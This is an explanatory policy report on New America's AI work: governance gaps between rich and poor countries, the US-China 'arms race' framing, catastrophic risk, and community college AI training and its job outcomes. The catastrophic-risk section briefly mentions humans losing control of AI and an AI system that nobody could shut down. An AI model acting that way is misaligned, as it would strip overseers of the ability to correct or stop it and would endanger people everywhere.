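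Gordon LaForge of New America and Robert Muggah and Gabriella Seiler of Igarapé made the fuller argument in an August 2024 brief. New America's *Bridging the AI Governance Divide* (2024) summarizes the brief as a warning about rules that rich countries write for themselves and poorer countries then import. The three had collected more than 470 sets of AI principles from 2011 to 2023. Europe, the United States and China produced nearly two-thirds of them, while Latin America and the Caribbean produced 5 percent and Africa 2 percent, according to the full text from T20 Brasil, part of a network of think tanks that advises the G20 group of large economies.

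These counts should be read with care because the reported totals differ. The brief's abstract gives a total of around 500, but New America's *AI, Sovereignty, and Global Inequality* (2024), a summary of a dinner discussion that September, cites the same brief for a total of at least 640. Counting documents also gives a company's ethics page the same weight as a national law. The UN body's co-chairs offer better evidence of the divide. In The Strategist's *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration*, they report that seven countries had joined every effort in a sample of major AI governance efforts outside the UN, while 118 had joined none.

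LaForge and his co-authors argue that the divide matters because priorities differ. Rich countries worry about the misuse of AI, while poorer ones have more to fear from "missed use," or going without tools that could improve health care, farming and schools. Rules designed to contain AI can make missed use worse. Kenyan legislators proposed requiring companies to get a costly government license to release a model, and local startups protested that this would stifle them. The authors sided with the startups. But they still want poorer countries to have rules, and cite São Paulo's use of American facial recognition and predictive policing tools despite concerns about racial discrimination.

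Some guests at New America's dinner thought the contrast between misuse and missed use was false, because people in poorer countries also value rights such as privacy. The São Paulo case supports them, because a Brazilian misidentified by a camera is harmed by misuse no matter how much her country also needs better clinics.

### What happened at the G20

The 2024 brief asked the G20 to negotiate a statement of AI governance goals that reflected poorer members' priorities, bring together the ministers responsible for digital policy, and create an Equitable AI Development Forum where countries could share data, computing power and expertise. The timing looked good because Brazil held the presidency and South Africa was next.

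The ministers had already been meeting in the G20's Digital Economy Working Group, and one of their declarations emphasized open source in AI development, according to Gimpel's *Democratizing AI systems as DPGs*. In September 2025, the United States rejected the declaration that South Africa had proposed in Cape Town. Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) reports that the working group ended with a statement from the chair alone, which left out formal language on rights-centered AI governance. The G20 does not appear to have set up the proposed forum. The Gavi idea continues mostly in discussions such as Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, where panelists considered how Gavi's lessons might apply to computing power.

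The G20 was always a weak instrument for this purpose. It works by consensus, so one large member can block a statement, and most of the 118 excluded countries have no seat of their own there either. The brief partly answered these objections by arguing that a nonbinding declaration could still set an agenda, and that the world would have to manage with a messy collection of overlapping institutions because a single global agency was "politically impossible." On that view, one institution's failure matters less if another takes over its work.

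The UN has partly done this. It has created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose second session is due in New York in May 2027. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, proposes a roadmap for it. The Dialogue could give poorer countries a say, but it does not supply the shared data and computing power that the brief called for. Brookings also reports that China hopes to build an alternative set of institutions, so the messy collection may turn into two rival sets.

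### From the "arms race" to a "third path"

New America published an early argument against treating AI as a contest with China, *Reframing the U.S.-China AI "Arms Race"*, by Justin Sherman, a cybersecurity policy fellow there who was still a student at Duke University. One of his two main objections is that the arms race metaphor implies one country will win everything, although the American and Chinese AI sectors depend on each other. The other is that it treats AI as one thing when the term covers many different technologies, according to HSToday's *China-U.S. Competition on AI*.

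In the March 2019 article *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'*, Sherman recommended both targeted sanctions on some Chinese entities and a national strategy to identify the AI applications most valuable to the American economy and military.

The metaphor has become more popular. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." Technology executives have also pushed the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper ad the day after Trump's inauguration, telling Trump that America must win the "AI War."

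Sherman's first reason has held up fairly well in the commercial market, where several Chinese models launched in early 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones, by the Asia Society's account. Market share does not show whether a lead in military AI could be decisive. His second reason has held up poorly, because a single general-purpose model can now write software, translate and analyze images. Despite their rivalry, the American and Chinese governments are working on a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, the subject of Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

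New America's language has moved closer to describing AI as a race. In its 2025 comments, it argued for spreading American open models because "continued U.S. dominance in AI innovation and governance depends upon it." Sherman had warned against much the same way of thinking, though different people wrote the comments, and they were trying to persuade the Trump administration. The recommendations are less combative and include research partnerships in poorer countries and a monitoring network open to institutions from established and emerging markets.

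New America used the phrase "third path" for the May 2026 workshop, the first in what it calls the Shangri La Series. The phrase could mean an alternative to the American and Chinese approaches, or a larger role for countries that belong to neither camp, but the listing gives only the title and dates. New America has also scheduled an event called "Who Will Govern AI?" for December 11, 2026. Its page for another event, *New Portrait of Computer Science Majors in the Age of AI* (2026), gives only a title and a date. Neither title is enough to show that New America has taken a new position.

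### Catastrophic risk gets little space

New America's main AI documents cover rights, access and public services far more than the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. The federal comments mention safety often, usually alongside fairness and accuracy, but do not discuss biological weapons or humans losing control of AI. Kleiman and colleagues had less reason to discuss these risks because they were writing about city services. The 2024 brief lists "loss of control" once, alongside privacy violations, weaponization and disinformation, and calls all of these risks valid before turning to missed use.

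LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, explains some of the reluctance. He sees calls to pause AI development, or to create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as efforts to contain the technology, and thinks such efforts would protect large companies in rich countries from new competitors. He adds that the world should not ignore misuse, but should give equal weight to the risks that matter to developing countries.

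The concern about entrenched companies is reasonable, and others share it. In September 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned of a transfer of power from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals." *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI telling the Security Council that same week that "we could lose control of the future to AI." LaForge could answer that Altman runs one of the companies that strict licensing might protect. That is a reason to examine the remedies Altman favors, but it does not reduce the danger.

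Sorting risks by geography works poorly for dangers on this scale. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that nobody could shut down, would threaten Kenya as much as the United States, and Kenya would have fewer means to respond. LaForge and his co-authors similarly warn that the conflict and migration caused by inequality will not stay within national borders. Two of New America's federal recommendations would help. A well-funded AI Safety Institute could test for dangerous capabilities, and the monitoring network is meant to give early warning of technical risks, though New America did not say how anyone should respond to a warning.

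## What does New America say about AI, jobs and education?

New America's work on AI and jobs focuses on training, above all at community colleges, which offer two-year degrees and job training at low cost. Shalin Jyotishi, who founded and runs the Future of Work and Innovation Economy Initiative, argued for this training before a House Appropriations subcommittee on March 4, 2026.

Jyotishi (2026), in *Strengthening Community Colleges for Advanced and Emerging Industries and the American Dream*, argued that Congress should pay to build up community colleges, because AI and other new technologies are making the labor market harder to prepare students for and these colleges get much less public money per student than four-year colleges. More than 900 community colleges enroll about 40 percent of American undergraduates, and nearly 57 percent of their students come from households with incomes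 below twice the federal poverty level. These students could get jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), where more than half of the country's 36 million workers need education beyond high school but not necessarily a bachelor's degree. Those workers tend to earn more than people with similar schooling in other fields. The job figures cover all of STEM and don't show how many workers need AI skills.

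He made two requests. One was to give the Education and Labor departments the money and mandate to work with the agencies that fund new technology, such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), and to report back to Congress. The departments and agencies would decide together which industries and regions to favor. As a model, he cited the NSF-funded National Applied AI Consortium, led by colleges in Miami, Houston and the Phoenix area, which had by then supported nearly 2,000 faculty and staff at more than 300 community colleges.

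Jyotishi also asked for a larger share of the Labor Department's Strengthening Community Colleges Training Grants to go to colleges that train people for advanced industries, especially in regions where the technology sector is likely to grow. The money would buy equipment and better labor market data, keep instructors up to date, and pay for more apprenticeships and internships. Jyotishi did not name a sum. CSET puts these grants at $265 million since 2021, which would be less than $300,000 per college if all community colleges shared it equally.

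New America has a stake in this request. In September 2024 it launched an accelerator with the NSF that helps community colleges build the same kind of capacity, with money from private philanthropy. In February 2026 it added two projects with the Association of Community College Trustees, one on work-based learning and the other on training trustees, according to ACCT (2026).

Jyotishi had been more critical of the administration the previous summer. New America's *How Community Colleges Can Realize the Promise of AI Action Plan* (2025) summarizes an op-ed in which he complained that Trump's plan mentioned community colleges only once, in a passage about national laboratories. In the testimony he quoted the same plan as support because it directs four federal agencies to make AI skills a core objective of their education and workforce funding. This was sensible in front of a Republican chairman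 and consistent with the op-ed, since the plan set a goal and he thought it had overlooked the colleges best placed to meet it. The Technology and Democracy programs' eight recommendations for the plan did not include job training.

The op-ed summary also refers to more than 1,100 community colleges "already offering AI training." This is probably an exaggeration, since New America had written six months earlier only that most states had at least one such offering, and the total number of colleges Jyotishi later gave Congress was below 1,100.

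AI was a small part of New America's education work that year. Its staff published more than 30 analyses opposing the administration's dismantling of the Education Department, according to its *Education & Work Year in Review 2025*. Jyotishi's colleague Mary Alice McCarthy testified to the same subcommittee in 2025 and asked Congress to reverse the administration's attacks on the department's programs and staff.

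### Inside a community college AI program

Luke Koslosky of CSET and Jyotishi made an earlier version of the argument in New America's *Community Colleges Can Expand Pathways To Artificial Intelligence Jobs* (2022). They thought the debate about AI talent paid too much attention to people with doctorates and too little to "middle-skill" jobs, which require more than a high school education but less than a bachelor's degree. They wrote that a third of the AI workforce had no bachelor's degree. They used CSET's broad definition of that workforce, which counts anyone who helps design, develop or deploy AI systems, and their list of AI-related occupations includes computer support specialists and logisticians. Many middle-skill AI jobs are therefore fairly ordinary technical or office jobs.

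Miami Dade College in Florida was one of the first community colleges to teach AI at this level. Antonio Delgado Fornaguera, a vice president there and a former New America fellow, describes the program in *Community Colleges Are Training the Applied AI Workforce*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In one assignment, a student has a language model draft a reply to a customer, checks the draft for accuracy and privacy problems, and records what the model got wrong and how she corrected it. Students can start with a three-course certificate and build on it toward an associate or bachelor's degree. The introductory course is open to everyone, but the college added math and programming requirements for machine learning after seeing students struggle.

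Delgado calls the aim AI "fluency," the ability to use AI in a repeatable process and explain the human decisions behind the result. He distinguishes it from basic AI literacy, which another New America team treats as a matter for schools. In a December 2025 brief, that team argued that children need general digital literacy before they can learn AI literacy, and mapped which states were ahead and which were behind. In May 2026, New America held a session on the administration's approach to AI literacy.

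More than 750 students took AI courses at Miami Dade in 2023–24, the first year of the associate degree, and more than 2,000 were taking them by fall 2025. About 60 percent were older than 26, and about 30 percent were older than 41. Women made up about 40 percent, which Delgado says is double the usual share in computer science. Most of the students are working adults adding a skill or changing careers, the group that a cheap local course suits best.

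The college had more trouble finding teachers than students. Its computer science faculty had no textbooks for this kind of course, so they trained with IBM, Microsoft and Intel while writing their own materials. A local foundation then paid for seven more full-time instructors and over 20 part-timers. Delgado reports that other colleges also lack qualified teachers, argue over which department should be responsible for AI, and wait for states to approve new degrees while the technology keeps changing.

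Koslosky and Jyotishi found several of the same obstacles in 2022, along with low completion rates and too little money to keep programs going after the first investment. They advised colleges to study the local job market with employers and development agencies before deciding whether to start an AI program, because some regions would never have much of an AI economy.

Employer demand is the hardest of these obstacles to judge. Work Shift's *Making Sure AI Training Pays Off* reports that few community college graduates are likely to get AI jobs at the top technology companies, although those companies supply many of the course materials. Delgado told Work Shift that the demand came from small businesses that wanted help using AI. New America's *Improving the Quality of AI Certificate Programs* (2025) is based on interviews with three students. One student at Central New Mexico Community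 College, whose program is a partnership with Intel, worried that he was learning one company's idea of AI skills. Another student there said his assignments were out of date by the time he finished them.

### Whose jobs did New America expect AI to take?

New America was studying automation well before ChatGPT. With Bloomberg, it convened more than 100 people from business, technology, politics and culture in five cities to imagine the next 10 to 20 years of work. The Shift Commission's *Work, Workers, and Technology* (2017) reduced the participants' 44 scenarios to four, based on whether there would be more or less work and whether it would come as steady jobs or separate tasks. The commission declined to say which was most likely. It also surveyed more than 1,000 Americans and found that only people earning $150,000 or more cared more about doing important work than having a stable income.

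New America's *Automation Potential for Jobs in Indianapolis* (Kinder, 2018) combined estimates of how much of each occupation's work existing technology could do with federal data on who worked where. The estimates were derived largely from a 2013 study by two Oxford researchers. The paper rated an occupation high risk if it scored at least 85 percent and low risk if it scored below 50 percent. By this measure, 337,900 people in the Indianapolis area, or 35 percent of all workers, had high-risk jobs. Those jobs paid an average of $31,085 a year, compared with $66,803 for low-risk jobs. Women held 55 percent of the high-risk jobs.

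| Occupation | Workers in the Indianapolis area | Average pay | Risk in the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salespersons | 30,250 | $24,960 | High |
| Fast food and similar workers | 23,890 | $18,530 | High |
| Accountants and auditors | 9,200 | $69,420 | High |
| Registered nurses | 23,640 | $63,340 | Low |
| Software developers (applications) | 5,470 | $83,530 | Low |
| Computer user support specialists | 4,850 | $54,400 | Low |

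Kinder concluded that automation would hurt low-skilled workers and women most, then spent a year interviewing people in those jobs. For *Worker Voices* (Kinder and Lenhart, 2019), New America researchers held 40 in-depth interviews with cashiers, shop and fast food workers, and clerical staff in four regions. They found that new technology at work could worsen the financial insecurity many of these workers already faced.

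The first large effects of generative AI have appeared among people who trained for work that New America rated as safe. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, put unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1 percent, and reported that philosophy and art history graduates were more likely to have jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, reported that many of them have taken jobs in retail and food service, which New America rated as among the easiest to automate.

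AI is not the only cause. Hollingsworth and Forster point out that huge numbers of students chose computer science during the coding boom and that hiring had surged during the pandemic. Kinder had also warned that her scores measured what was technically possible, not how likely employers were to automate a job. But the study's main purpose was to produce the ranking, and a city that used it to plan retraining might have sent cashiers to learn programming.

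The Shift Commission did better on this point because it made a vaguer claim, that automation could now affect people at every skill level. Its individual members were less reliable. For example, the head of a company that connects customers with local tradespeople expected both plumbers and graphic designers to flourish because their work is not routine. By late 2024, Work Shift was reporting research showing that online freelance postings for writing and coding fell 21 percent relative to manual work after ChatGPT appeared, and that postings for graphic design fell by a similar amount after image generators arrived.

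Enrollment fell by more than 10 percent in both computer science and computer programming in 2025–26, while enrollment in healthcare and engineering grew by about 3 percent on average, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Fortune (2026). New America has begun to look at these students too, and scheduled an event on computer science majors for December 1, 2026.

### Do the courses pay off?

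Jyotishi's case depends on AI training leading to better jobs, and New America has been fairly candid about how little it knows about whether it does. *Community Colleges Unite to Scale AI Workforce Education* (August 2024) conceded that "more work is needed" to make sure that the programs are good and lead to gainful employment. Six months later, New America wrote that the career value of AI certificates was still unclear compared with degrees. It cited a 2016 federal survey in which a quarter of adults with a postsecondary certificate said it had not been useful for getting a job, and 40 percent said it had not raised their pay. That survey is now ten years old and covered certificates in all subjects, so it gives reason for caution about AI courses but doesn't establish whether they help.

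Better evidence would need data that many colleges don't collect. Work Shift reported that Rutgers University researchers examined noncredit job training in five states and found that only two recorded who completed a program, and only Maryland tracked what people earned afterward. By summer 2026 the AI consortium had trained more than 3,000 faculty and staff at 550 colleges and universities, but Delgado describes measuring completion, job placement and wage gains as the next step. He names one Miami Dade graduate who now labels data and evaluates language models for a recruitment company.

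Even good wage data would be hard to interpret. One of the three certificate students New America interviewed already had a master's degree and a job as a digital strategy manager at CVS Health. If he earns more in two years, the certificate may explain little of the increase. A fair test would compare students with similar applicants who did not get a place. Jyotishi asked Congress for better data on which jobs and skills are changing, but a requirement to track graduates' wages would better show whether the funding works.

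Some of the news from 2026 supports him. Hollingsworth and Forster describe a computer science student who sent out hundreds of unsuccessful applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI within the company. Colleges told them that smaller businesses were doing more of the hiring, which matches what Delgado had seen in Miami. But the student had a bachelor's degree from Tulane University. If graduates like him now want these jobs, someone with a three-course certificate will struggle to compete unless they already know the business they are applying to. The courses probably help most when an accountant or logistics supervisor takes them to keep a job or get better at it.

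All of this assumes that people will keep their jobs as AI changes them. Kinder made that assumption explicit in 2018, when she expected technology to eliminate some high-risk jobs but change many more, and concluded that workers would need to keep learning. In a 2025 article on certificates, New America repeated industry leaders' claim that AI won't necessarily replace people, but people with AI skills will. If AI can do a whole job, including the checking and documenting that Miami Dade teaches, training someone to do that job with AI only delays the problem. CSET estimates that technical skills already go out of date in less than five years on average.

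New America's fullest answer to that possibility is still from 2017, when the Shift Commission discussed a universal basic income, wage subsidies for elder care and other underpaid work, and tax credits for people who care for relatives. The commission offered these ideas for further study and recommended none of them. J.D. Vance, now vice president, was a member and complained that both parties treated retraining as a cure-all even though past attempts had not worked very well.

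In the summer of 2018, four Georgetown students based at New America interviewed 13 drivers, shop workers and office staff in the Washington area. *Local Perspectives from Workers on Automation and the Future of Work* (Abanin, González-Alarcón and colleagues, 2018) reported that none of the 13 brought up training unprompted. Several had business ideas but lacked the time and financial security to try them. Thirteen interviews cannot represent a workforce, but they suggest that a free course is of limited use to someone who cannot afford to work fewer hours. Delgado makes a related point when he asks funders to pay for childcare, transportation and emergency aid as well as teaching.

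In his testimony, Jyotishi did not discuss what should happen if there are fewer jobs to train for. The subcommittee funds training and does not write tax law, so proposing a basic income there would have been out of place. His argument for community colleges is stronger than his argument for AI courses. The same colleges train nurses and people in the skilled trades, and students are already moving toward healthcare. If AI takes over more office work, those older programs may be the better use of the money.
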